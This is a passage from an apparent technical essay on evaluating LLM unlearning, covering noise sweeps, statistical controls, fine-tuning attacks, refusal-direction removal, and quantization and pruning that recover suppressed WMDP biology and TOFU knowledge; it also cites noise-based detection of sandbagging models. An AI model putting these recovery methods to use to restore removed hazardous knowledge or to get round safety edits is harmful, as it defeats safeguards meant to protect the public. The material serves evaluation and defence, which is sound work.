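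Random and worst-case changes can give different verdicts on residual knowledge, so a method that passes one kind of test may fail the other. On small CIFAR-5, Hsu and colleagues found ratios above 1 for most methods under Gaussian noise. NTK, NGD and SCRUB stayed above 1 under ten steps of PGD, but six others, including gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning on the retain set, came out near 1. Random noise was the harsher test for those six, even though PGD is the stronger attack.

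### What input noise can tell us about weight noise

The two kinds of noise are more alike than they look. Suppose a weight matrix *W* receives an activation *x*, and the tester adds noise σ*E* to the matrix, where every entry of *E* is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation 1. The output is then

$$(W+\sigma E)\,x = Wx + \sigma Ex, \qquad \sigma Ex \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2\|x\|^2 I).$$

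For a single input to a single matrix, weight noise is the same as activation noise with standard deviation σ‖*x*‖. Embeddings are also weights, stored in a table with one row per token, so step 2 of ActPert amounts to adding weight noise to the few rows for the name's tokens. ActPert's γ of 0.01 equals the largest value that Tice and colleagues used when adding noise to all of a model's weights.

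Weight noise and activation noise differ once there is more than one input or layer. Weight noise stays fixed while the model reads a question, so similar activations receive similar noise, whereas activation noise can be fresh for every token. Unlike weight noise, noise added to a name passes through earlier layers before reaching the ones that unlearning changed, and it obscures the word the model needs to look up the fact. Dang and colleagues found that layers just after an unlearning edit respond less to noise.

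If input noise helps an unlearned model but not the control, that is evidence of suppressed knowledge, whatever effect weight noise would have. If input noise changes nothing, weight noise could still reveal suppressed knowledge, because it reaches parts of the model that input noise may barely disturb. Neither result gives a good estimate of how large an improvement a weight-noise sweep would show.

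Input noise has the advantage of leaving the unlearned model unchanged. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* objects that editing weights or fine-tuning produces a new model instead of probing the unlearned one. This objection is weaker against random weight noise than against fine-tuning, because random noise carries no information about the forget set, but a tester can answer it fully only by adding the same noise to the control.

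Weight noise can also destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. Hsu and colleagues' experiments include an unlearning method called Fisher, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that matter little to the retain set. On small CIFAR-5, it lowered retain-set accuracy from 99.9% to 92.7%. A tester could shape the noise the same way to keep the model working at higher noise scales, but the noise might then erase the forgotten material faster than it disturbs the suppression.

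### The missing experiment

TOFU is the obvious place to run the missing sweep, because it comes with a control. Its 5% split has 200 questions about ten invented authors. The experiment would need seven versions of one language model:

- the original, fine-tuned on all the authors;
- the never-trained control, fine-tuned on the remaining authors only;
- four unlearned models, made with GradDiff, NPO, RMU and rejection tuning;
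- the original again, with a prompt telling it to pretend not to know the ten authors.

The last version shows whether the sweep can find knowledge that is certainly there. If noise doesn't help that model, a flat result for the others is only weak evidence that they lack the knowledge.

The tester would add Gaussian noise to all the weights at the seven coarse scales suggested earlier, from 0.0001 to 0.01, with 20 seeds at each. Each noised model would answer the 200 forget-set and 200 retain-set questions as multiple choice. That comes to 56,000 answers per version and 392,000 in total, fewer than a full sweep of the WMDP biology questions takes for a single model. The main result for each unlearned model would be its change in forget-set accuracy minus the control's, as in the fine-tuning comparison on CIFAR-10, averaged over the seeds at each noise scale. A positive difference could mean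 the unlearned model improved, as in a bump, or lost accuracy more slowly than the control, as NTK did, so the tester should also publish both accuracy curves and the spread across seeds.

Experiments on TOFU would not show how facts learned in pretraining respond to noise. To test that, someone could train a small language model from scratch twice, once with a chosen set of documents and once without, then unlearn the documents from the first model and run the same noise sweep on both. This would take far less compute than retraining a model with seven billion weights.

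## How to tell recovered knowledge from an accidental rise

Suppose the unlearned model's accuracy in that experiment climbs from 25% to 29% at one noise scale before it falls. The noise may have broken the suppression, or it might have improved something unrelated to the forgotten material. The rise could also be chance, because the tester picked the best of hundreds of scores, and even a model that knows nothing will show a small rise if the tester tries enough draws. A substantial rise is not proof of suppressed knowledge either, because noise can substantially improve a model that already shows its true ability. Tice and colleagues expected this only in "exceedingly rare edge cases", but later work has found that it is common in large models.

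### How much luck can add

Take 1,000 four-option questions and a model that guesses on all of them. Its true accuracy is 25%, but the score on any one run scatters around that figure with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{1000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A full sweep has 500 noised evaluations. The highest of 500 independent Gaussian draws is on average 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 29.2%. That gives an improvement ratio φ of 1.17 with nothing recovered. For *n* questions and a true accuracy of *p*, the ratio that luck produces is roughly

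$$\varphi_{\text{luck}} \approx 1 + 3.04\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}.$$

The table shows how strongly this depends on the size of the test and the starting accuracy.

| Questions | True accuracy | Standard error (points) | Best of 500 | φ from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% | 1.5 | 68.6% | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 1.4 | 29.2% | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.7 | 7.1% | 1.42 |
| 200 | 25% | 3.1 | 34.3% | 1.37 |
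| 40 | 25% | 6.8 | 45.8% | 1.83 |

The last row uses the size of TOFU's 1% split, where a guessing model could seem to recover a fifth of the answers. The 5% row could describe an unlearned model that mostly writes nonsense, and its φ reaches 1.42 even though accuracy rises by only two points. The baseline is also a single measurement, subject to sampling error. If the guessing model scored 23.6% without added noise, one standard error below its expected accuracy, the same best score of 29.2% would give a φ of 1.24.

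These figures are somewhat too high for a real sweep because the 500 evaluations are not independent. At very small noise scales, the model gives nearly the same answers every time. A tester can allow for this without running the model again by saving the answers from all 500 evaluations, shuffling the answer key across the questions, and finding the best of the 500 scores against the shuffled key. Repeating the shuffling and scoring 1,000 times shows what best scores to expect by chance. A real best score that beats 99% of the shuffled ones is unlikely to be luck, but it could still come from general knowledge, which a never-trained control also has.

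### Whether a high ratio is enough without a control

Tice and colleagues argue that the rises they saw are distinctive enough "to function as standalone signals", so a tester doesn't need a normal model for comparison. That is convincing for the largest ratios, since luck doesn't produce a φ of 2.5 on a reasonably long test, but less convincing for moderate ones. Their own analysis also relies on normal models throughout. Half of the training data for their main classifier came from normal models. They also set a threshold at the highest ratio that a model reached on a benchmark when it was not sandbagging. They report that a single noise trial on the same model when sandbagging had an 82% chance of beating that threshold, but the figure fell to 61% for Llama-3-8B and 58% for the maths problems. They suspect that small samples of maths problems caused false positives for Llama.

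The classifier worked on models left out of its training, so a cut-off learned from some models can work on others, but it would work badly on unlearned models. Normal models usually score well above chance, where luck adds little, and the ones tested had ratios between 1.000 and 1.143. An unlearned model that scores 25% on 1,000 questions can reach 1.17 by luck, so a cut-off just above the normal range could flag it even if it had forgotten everything.

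A tester can also easily get a normal version of a prompted model by removing the prompt. An unlearned model has no prompt to remove, and its original version still has the knowledge.

### Noise can improve a model that hides nothing

A normal model can also improve for reasons other than luck. Gan and Isola added noise at σ = 0.005, the middle of Tice and colleagues' range, to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, using 500 random draws for each model. The share of draws that matched or beat the original model rose with model size, from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

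"Matched or beat" is a generous standard because about half of the draws would meet it if noise only scattered the scores evenly around the original. The 64% could therefore be mostly due to large models tolerating this much noise. But the share of draws that improved accuracy by at least five points also rose with model size. With a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the best of the draws, chosen on 200 training questions, also beat the original on separate test questions, so those gains were not just luck in the selection.

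Sandbagging probably doesn't explain the improvements either. Gan and Isola got large improvements from OLMo-3-7B Base, whose developers have published its training data and recipe, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform.

The improvements were also specialised. Across seven tasks, including maths, coding, story writing and chemistry, noise draws that helped with one task often hurt others, and this pattern grew stronger with model size. An ordinary large model with no suppressed knowledge can therefore improve on the forget set while getting worse on the retain set, so this result does not establish that the noise recovered suppressed knowledge. Testing on the retain set can show that noise improved the model in general, but only a control can show that the noise did not simply happen to favour the kind of question in the forget set.

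### Where the improvements come from

Many of the improvements from adding noise were only in the format of the answer. Gan and Isola had 50 selected noised versions of a three-billion-weight Qwen model vote on each GSM8K answer. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had reached the right answer but written it in a form the automatic checker rejected, and the noised models fixed the format. On another 12.3%, they corrected a wrong answer.

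Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the model's weights unchanged and instead added a random number to the score of each token in its vocabulary. Each set of random numbers stayed the same for every question, so it made the model slightly more likely to use some tokens and less likely to use others. The researchers picked the 50 sets out of 1,000 that did best on a small group of questions and combined the resulting answers by vote. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise with the same number of draws. Across 28 combinations of model and task, also with matched draws, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22.

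Such a rise can be misleading, as it was on a chemistry task where the model had to sort reactions into classes. Random output biases raised its accuracy from 28.6% to 42.7%, partly by making it choose the most common class more often, while weight noise raised it to 39.4%. When Dufour and colleagues gave every class equal weight, the biases scored 26.7% and weight noise scored 29.7%. With a smaller Qwen model, weight noise raised accuracy to 24.9%, but the noised models chose the most common class for 76% of the reactions, and always choosing it would have scored 31.9%.

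These experiments don't show that weight noise only shifts word preference. Dufour and colleagues tested models with at most seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola's effect was strongest in larger models. They also measured the votes of 50 selected versions, whereas the noise test usually reports a single noised model. Their analysis suggests that the effect of weight noise changes with its size. They used a simple approximation in which next-token scores shift in proportion to the noise. It reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's top choice at σ = 0.001, but only 25.3% at σ = 0.006. Even where the approximation works well, weight noise can shift the scores differently for each question, which a fixed bias cannot do.

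In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the weight-noise search on 18 models. They drew 300 noised versions at each of several noise scales, kept the 20 that did best on 32 questions, and tested those 20 on 64 new questions. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had at least one version that still gained ten points or more on the new questions. On average, 20% of the selected versions gained that much.

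The second scoring was essential because, at an accuracy of around 50%, the best 20 of 300 noised versions would score about 17 points above average on 32 questions through luck alone. The second scoring used only 64 questions, so a noised model whose answers were independent of the original's would still gain ten points by luck about one time in eight. But in ten of the models, at most 3% of the selected versions passed, so luck cannot have played a large part. In two models, 87% passed. Large improvements from noise are therefore real, but they vary a great deal between models, and a tester can't assume that a given model is free of them.

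### Why facts differ from skills

Nearly all of these improvements are on tasks where the question contains everything needed to answer it. A model that can do sums but often skips a step may do better after almost any small change that makes it do so less often, so the noise doesn't have to supply any information.

Recalling an arbitrary fact is different. Consider again the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, put to a control that never saw the answer. Write θ_c for the control's weights and *Y* for the true answer. The noise is independent of *Y*, so

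$$I(\theta_c + \sigma\varepsilon,\; Y) = 0$$

at every noise scale. Each noised version of the control has an even chance of being right, and no amount of noise changes that. The only step that uses the answer key is the tester's choice of the best draw. A choice among 500 draws can carry at most log₂ 500, or about nine bits, of information about the key. The full key to 1,000 four-option questions contains about 2,000 bits. If the facts are unrelated to each other, none of the nine bits helps with questions that the tester left out when choosing. A rise that persists on those questions must come from the weights.

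The experiments by Gröger and colleagues fit this argument. Besides GSM8K, they ran the search on nine simpler behaviours. Two of these, a letter cipher and a lookup table of words, depended on arbitrary rules that no model could have learned in pretraining. The search found no noisy version of any of the 18 models that passed either task. It did find versions that passed the tasks of copying text, repeating it under a condition, and writing in bullet points, all of which a model can already do.

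In a separate experiment, they trained a fixed vector, added to the activations at each layer, to teach a model six rules for sorting lists of made-up words. The vector worked on new lists only when a linear readout could already extract the answer from the model's activations before this training. Even a trained vector seems to rely on what the model already represents, so random noise is unlikely to supply knowledge the model lacks.

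A rise in accuracy after adding noise can be evidence of suppressed knowledge, but the lack of a rise doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. None of the noised versions of the model answered in French or in the style of a pirate, although the trained vectors brought out both behaviours to some degree.

Most forget sets fall between arithmetic and arbitrary facts. TOFU's invented authors and a private person's phone number are close to arbitrary facts. WMDP is further from them because it also draws on skills and general biology, and noise might improve either in a control model that was never trained on the forget set. A five-point rise on private details is therefore better evidence of suppressed knowledge than the same rise on WMDP, provided the rise also appears on new questions.

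### Other false signals

Unlearning often damages more than the knowledge it targets, and noise may repair some of that damage. If noise weakened the scrambling in an RMU model, for example, the model could use its general biology knowledge on WMDP questions, and its score would rise without any hazardous fact coming back. The rise could even be larger than the control's. If the unlearned model goes from 25% to 30% while the control, which never had the hazardous knowledge, stays at 30%, the unlearned model has gained five points more but has only matched the control. A tester should therefore compare final scores as well as changes.

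An accidental rise can also come from a shift in the model's preference between answer letters, similar to the chemistry result. Suppose the correct answer is C on 30% of the questions and A on 20%. A model that always answers A scores 20%. If noise makes it always answer C, it scores 30%, a φ of 1.5, even though its answers don't depend on the questions. Asking each question four times, with the options moved so that the correct answer appears once under each letter, and averaging the results corrects for this. A model that always gives the same letter then scores exactly 25%.

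The tester can also borrow Dufour and colleagues' method by recording the unlearned model's scores for the four letters once, then adding random biases to them hundreds of times, which takes almost no computation. If that raises accuracy as much as weight noise does, the weight noise may have only shifted the model's preferences among the letters. The model may still have the knowledge, though, because a strong preference for one letter can hide a correct ranking of the options.

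Changes in format can have the largest effect. A model trained to refuse, or one that answers in gibberish, may give a readable answer to only a fifth of the questions. If it guesses on those, it scores 5%. Noise that makes it pick a letter every time would raise that to 25%, a φ of 5, though it is still guessing. Comparing the model's probabilities for the four letters avoids this problem because it yields an answer to every question. If the tester has to read answers from generated text, it helps to report the share of unreadable answers at each noise scale and the accuracy on the rest.

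### A protocol for reading a rise

The following procedure deals with luck first and then compares the unlearned model with the control.

1. Before the sweep, fix the noise scales, the number of seeds and the scoring rule. Split the forget-set questions at random into two halves, keeping questions about the same fact together.
2. Run the whole sweep on the first half and choose the noise scale and seed with the highest accuracy.
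3. Score that one noised model on the second half, alongside the model without noise.
4. Do the same for the never-trained control, letting it choose its own best scale and seed. A draw that suits one set of weights has no reason to suit another.
5. Score both models, with and without their chosen noise, on retain-set questions.
6. Swap the halves and repeat.

The second half removes the selection effect because its questions were not used to choose the perturbation. In a related result, Dufour and colleagues prove that selecting the best scorers is no better than picking at random if a perturbation's score on one set of questions does not help predict its answers on another. They also warn that a noised model can overfit a selection set of 200 questions, meaning that it suits those questions in particular.

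Splitting the questions increases the standard error at 25% accuracy from 1.4 points to 1.9, because each half has only 500 questions. A draw that really helps may also lose to a luckier one on the first half. The tester can reduce that risk by taking the ten best draws to the second half, as Gröger and colleagues did with 20. Since ten draws give ten chances to succeed, the threshold for each should rise from roughly 1.6 standard errors to 2.6.

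If the rise on the second half is clearly larger than the control's, and the unlearned model scores higher than the control's best, the noise has probably recovered knowledge. A similar rise on the retain set would suggest that the noise repaired the model in general. A flat or falling retain score rules out that explanation, but the control is still needed because noise can also improve ordinary models on specific tasks.

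### When there is no control

One substitute for the control is a set of questions that match the forget set in style and subject but are about things the model can't have seen, such as invented virus strains or discoveries made after its training data ended. Because the subject is the same, these questions should also trigger the suppression, but the model has no knowledge of the answers to recover. Any rise in the score on them shows how much noise can raise scores through luck, format and preference. With OLMo, a tester could check the published training data to confirm that a particular fact is absent.

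Matched questions are not a complete replacement. Real questions contain clues that a knowledgeable model can use to rule out wrong options, and invented ones may not. The tester can give both sets to several models that lack the knowledge and check whether the invented questions are about as easy to guess as the real ones.

Another substitute is a model pretrained on data that excludes the topic. It should be similar in size and design to the unlearned model, and ideally come from the same developer. It could then show how noise affects general ability in a model that lacks the dangerous facts. But filters miss documents, so the model may have learned more about the topic than intended. It also has different weights, and noise may affect it differently, so small differences between the two models' results mean little.

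Whichever comparison is available, the tester should also ask some of the questions without options and read the answers. Guessing gives the right letter a quarter of the time but almost never gives the correct name of a protein. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each answer should judge them, since a check of sampled answers recovered from unlearned models found only 40–47% to be genuine. Noise can damage written answers more than multiple-choice ones, so a clear rise in multiple-choice accuracy still counts if the written answers are wrong, but it is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge.

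### An invented example

In this invented example, a tester has a forget set of 1,000 four-option questions, an unlearned model and a never-trained control. On the first half of the questions, the unlearned model scores 26.0% without noise and 44.0% with its best noise draw, a φ of 1.69. The control goes from 27.2% to 32.6%, a φ of 1.20. The control's rise is about the size expected by chance with 500 questions and 500 draws.

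The tester then scores each model's chosen draw on the second half and the retain set, and repeats the second-half questions with the options in all four positions.

| Test | Unlearned, no noise | Unlearned, noise | Control, no noise | Control, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, second half | 25.6% | 40.0% | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Same questions, options rotated | 25.4% | 36.2% | 26.9% | 27.6% |
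| Retain set | 57.0% | 55.4% | 58.2% | 56.8% |

The unlearned model gains 14.4 points on the second half, compared with 1.4 for the control. The 13.0-point difference is a little over three standard errors if we treat the four scores as independent. Accuracy on the retain set falls slightly in both models, so noise has not improved the unlearned model overall.

Rotating the options reduces the difference to 10.1 points, so about three points of the apparent recovery came from a shift towards letters that happened to be correct more often. The remaining difference is about two and a half standard errors, and the unlearned model's final score of 36.2% is well above the control's 27.6%.

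To estimate how much knowledge that represents, suppose the noised model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and does as well as the noised control on the rest. If *a* is its accuracy and *c* is the control's, then

$$a = k + (1-k)c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = \frac{a-c}{1-c} = \frac{0.362-0.276}{1-0.276} \approx 0.12.$$

The tester now asks 200 of the second-half questions without options. The noised unlearned model seems to get 27 right, compared with 4 before noise. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote the answers accepts 21 of the 27 and rejects the other six, which list several names or give only a vague description. The noised control gets 5 right. The difference is 16 questions, or 8%, roughly in line with the estimate of 12%.

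The tester can conclude that the unlearned model still held at least some of the forgotten facts. The true share is probably higher than 12%, since the noise will have damaged some facts and failed to release others. If the control had also risen from 26.8% to 39% on the second half, the tester would have learned only that this kind of noise helps with this kind of question, not whether unlearning had worked.

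## What targeted attacks and compression recover that random noise may miss

If noise does not raise an unlearned model's accuracy, the knowledge may be gone, or the noise may have failed to reveal it. A targeted attack, which uses training data, gradients or a computed direction, can help distinguish these cases. So can compression, which makes a model smaller by rounding or deleting weights and erases many small edits as a side effect. Both methods have recovered forgotten answers from language models, in some cases nearly all of them.

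### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

In the test Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024, the attacker gets some of the forgotten facts and tries to recover the rest. They split the facts into five groups of 157, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that training on four groups teaches the model nothing about the fifth and any answers that return must already have been in the weights.

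They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, the birthdays of invented people, and WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Their strict filter kept only 785 of about 3,260 WMDP questions. They made the model unlearn the facts as plain sentences and tested it with multiple-choice questions, so the test did not depend on the wording used in unlearning.

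The result of at least 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy, after both received the same fine-tuning. Guessing inflates this ratio. If the original scored 70%, a model that only guessed would score 25%, which is a ratio of 36%. A ratio of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6%. Counting only accuracy above 25%, it would have recovered about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

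As a control for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score was 31.2%. That was the highest score from 36 combinations of training settings and stopping points, and a model that only guessed would reach about 30% by luck when scored this way, so the control probably learned nothing about the fifth group.

Deeb and Roger also tested a harder case, in which they taught a model the birthdays with half of its layers frozen, then trained the other half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 32%, but fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 92%. So the test can work even when a model suppresses facts about particular people rather than a whole subject.

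The fine-tuning test would miss suppressed knowledge if each fact were suppressed in a different part of the model, because training on some facts would then not recover the others. Adding noise to all the weights does not depend on a shared mechanism, so it could in principle find that knowledge. The fine-tuning test also needs facts that nobody can infer from each other, so it cannot test for skills such as programming.

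### Recovered knowledge or a repaired model

Accuracy after fine-tuning can also mislead, whether or not it rises. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested models that had unlearned WMDP through 11 different methods. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the same 50 documents from the forget set, then asked the WMDP questions again. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on general questions.

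| Unlearning method | Biology, before attack | Biology, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| GradDiff | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 25.7% |

The RMU model recovered almost everything. The two models at the bottom recovered almost nothing because unlearning had damaged them so badly that they scored at chance on every subject, not only the unlearned ones, and a little fine-tuning did not repair them. A noise sweep on either model would probably give a flat curve for the same reason.

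The result for gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B is harder to interpret. Unlearning had reduced the model's general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%, and the fine-tuning attack then raised its WMDP accuracy by 16.5 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The attack may have only repaired the general damage, letting the model use general knowledge to rule out wrong options.

This attack also trains on the forget set, so it gives weaker evidence of suppressed knowledge than Deeb and Roger's test. Three unlearning methods had barely changed Llama-3.1-8B, and training the resulting models on the same 50 documents raised their scores by less than one point. This shows that the documents add little to a model that already has the knowledge, but it doesn't show how much a model without the knowledge would learn from them.

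Ataee and Triantafillou use gradients to tell the damaged models from the others without an attack. For each weight *i*, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a collection of texts *C*:

$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

They then measure how much unlearning changed these values. RMU changed them by 7.05% on forget-set text and 0.24% on Wikipedia text, while gradient ascent changed them by 4.17% and 15.26%. Llama models with a large change on forget-set text and a small one on Wikipedia regained much of their accuracy when attacked. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the change on forget-set text and the accuracy recovered was 0.65.

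They also estimated how much unlearning changed the curvature of the loss, by randomly nudging each weight up or down by 0.001. On forget-set text, the change was 52% for RMU, but even models that unlearning had hardly altered showed about 22%. The measure also gives only the size of the change, so it does not show whether Gaussian noise would raise or lower the forget loss.

### Three attacks on six unlearned models

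An independent project in 2026 compared three ways to recover knowledge from six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had unlearned the WMDP biology material with a different method. The methods were RMU, NPO, GradDiff, IDK-AP, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU. IDK-AP trains a model to say it doesn't know while keeping its other answers, and the two ILU methods add a training term meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

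The project first tested whether the models were refusing to answer, by looking for a single direction in their activations that controls refusal. Only ILU-RMU had a clean refusal direction. Removing it cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not recover, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. In that model, forgetting and refusing were separate. Unlearning had already reduced the IDK-AP model's refusal rate to 0%, so it had no refusals left to remove.

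The next attack came from Arditi and Chughtai, who had used it on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. It computes the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations on forget-set prompts, then removes that direction from the unlearned model's activations. The last attack was ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that contains no biology.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Direction removed | Fine-tuned on maths | MMLU before and after fine-tuning |
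|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed gain | 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | No confirmed gain | 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |

Removing the direction recovered 57% of what RMU had taken away, and training on maths recovered over 90%. The starting scores differed by up to 0.3 points between the two experiments. Since maths problems cannot teach virology, the RMU model must have kept most of the biology knowledge it needed. The ILU term helped RMU resist fine-tuning but did not help it resist removal of the direction.

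GradDiff has the same problem as gradient ascent on Zephyr. Its biology score doubled after fine-tuning, but so did its MMLU score, which had been at chance. Fine-tuning therefore restored the model's general ability to answer questions, so the biology score alone cannot show how much hazardous knowledge came back.

The project then had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out their reasoning on questions they got right only after the direction was removed. For RMU, the reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of the sampled cases. In 23%, the model picked the right option but its reasoning did not support that choice, and in 37% the reasoning was incoherent or contradicted the answer. For ILU-RMU, the figures were 47%, 10% and 43%.

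Part of this comes from damage that predates the attack. Among answers that had been right all along, only 63% for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU had sound reasoning, while the original model contradicted itself about 6.7% of the time. Still, if 40% is representative, at least ten of the 25.9 points RMU gained reflect knowledge that the model can explain. The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 30 answers, which would give each figure a standard error of around nine points.

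The NPO model is a more extreme case. Removing the direction more than doubled its multiple-choice score, but the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. A tester who looked only at the probabilities of the four letters would rank it as the most successful recovery of the six.

### What the failure of random directions means for noise

The project also removed random directions from the activations and, separately, a control direction built by the same procedure as the real one. None of these removals produced a significant gain. This is the most direct evidence so far that an undirected change to an unlearned model's activations can fail where a computed one succeeds.

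Removing a direction *u* of length 1 from an activation *h* gives

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u.$$

Removing *u* from *h* changes only the part of *h* that lies along *u*. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so for a random *u* that part is typically 1/√4096 of the activation's length, or about 1.6%. The computed direction captures the shift that unlearning caused on forget-set text, which removing a random direction leaves almost unchanged.

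The result fits the argument against using noise to reverse unlearning, but it only weakly tests whether noise can disrupt suppression. Activation noise at 10% of the average activation length makes a change about six times as large as the project's, and noise at 50% makes one about 32 times as large. A full weight-noise sweep also alters every layer and tries hundreds of draws, while the project tried only several random directions.

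The failure of random directions shows that a small random disturbance was not enough for these models. It doesn't show whether a large one would break the suppression before it damaged the knowledge. The same models would be good ones to test this on, because the computed direction and the maths fine-tuning have already shown that at least two of them, RMU and ILU-RMU, still contain knowledge that can be recovered.

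### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model before release so that it needs less memory. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Like random noise, neither method uses any information about the forget set, but their changes are not random, because the change to each weight depends on the weight itself.

In its simplest form, quantization with a step of Δ turns a weight *w* into

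$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right).$$

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, use this to state when rounding hides an unlearning edit. If unlearning changed a weight from *w* to *w* + δ, the edit disappears whenever both numbers round to the same value. For weights spread evenly between the rounding points, the share that land on a new value is

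$$\frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}\qquad\text{for } |\delta|<\Delta.$$

In a matrix whose weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, rounding to four bits allows 16 values, about 0.013 apart. If unlearning moved every weight by 0.0001, only about 0.75% of them would round to a new value. The rest would round to the same values as in the original model.

Gaussian noise leaves the unlearning edit in place, so over many draws the noised weights average to the unlearned weights rather than the original ones.

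The 2024 paper *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* first showed that the effect matters in practice. Rounding the weights of unlearned Llama-2-7B models to four bits recovered a substantial part of the news and book text they had supposedly forgotten. A developer could therefore test a model at full precision, find that it had forgotten the text, and then release a compressed copy that can still reproduce some of it.

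### Compression on TOFU

A second independent project in 2026 repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU's 10% split and added pruning. The average probability that each model gave to the correct answer was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for the never-trained control.

| Compression | GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.033 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
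| 4-bit rounding | 0.672 | 0.210 | 0.649 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 0.187 | 0.112 | 0.124 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 0.979 | 0.333 | 0.963 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.940 |

All three unlearned models started below the control. This suggests suppression, because a model that had never seen the authors would give the right answers more probability. Pruning 30% of the weights brought all three back to about 0.94. Pruning could not have raised a control to that score, because deleting weights adds no information about invented authors.

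Pruning also improved the GradDiff model's general ability. Unlearning had reduced its score on a combined measure to 0.465, compared with 0.648 for the control, and pruning 20% of the weights raised it to 0.637. A developer who checked only this score would conclude that pruning had helped and would not notice that the forgotten answers had returned.

Pruning works so well here because unlearning made many of its largest changes to the smallest weights. In one group of matrices, 76% of the weights that GradDiff changed most were among the smallest 10%. Pruning sets these weights to zero, as it would in the original model, which removes that part of the edit.

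The project did not establish why unlearning favours small weights, but the number format may be part of the reason. If the unlearning run stored its weights in bfloat16, a training step of 0.00001 would be too small to change a weight near 0.02, where neighbouring values are 0.00012 apart. The same step could change a weight near 0.001, where they are about 0.000008 apart. Many of the larger weights would therefore never change.

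### Why rounding may also act like noise

The rounding condition explains only part of the 4-bit results. The three methods changed each weight by about 0.000013 to 0.000057 on average. In the example matrix, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, changes of that size would make 0.1% to 0.4% of the weights round to a different value at four bits. At eight bits, where the step is about 0.0008, the share would be 2% to 7%. So over 90% of the weights would round to the same value as in the original model even at eight bits, yet 8-bit rounding recovered almost nothing.

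This is probably because the few weights that do change move by a whole step. If a share |δ|/Δ of the weights each move by Δ, the average movement is still δ. Rounding therefore preserves the edit on average, but replaces many tiny changes with a few large ones. At eight bits this rough copy of the edit still seems good enough to suppress the answers, but at four bits the copy is much rougher.

Four-bit rounding also disturbs the whole model far more than eight-bit rounding does. The typical rounding error is Δ/√12, which is about 0.0002 at eight bits and 0.004 at four bits in the example matrix. The four-bit error is well inside the range of noise scales that Tice and colleagues tested, so some of the recovery at four bits may come from the disturbance itself, in the way the noise test assumes.

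Edit size alone doesn't explain how well an unlearned model resists 4-bit rounding. SimNPO's edits were about twice as large as GradDiff's, and its model resisted rounding much better, as the rounding condition predicts. But RMU's edits were the smallest of the three, and rounding recovered slightly less knowledge from its model than from GradDiff's.

A tester could separate the two explanations with the same TOFU models by measuring the rounding error in each matrix, then adding Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to the unrounded weights. If the noise restored the answers as well as rounding did, disturbing the weights would be enough to recover them. If it did not, the recovery must depend on how rounding affects the edit.

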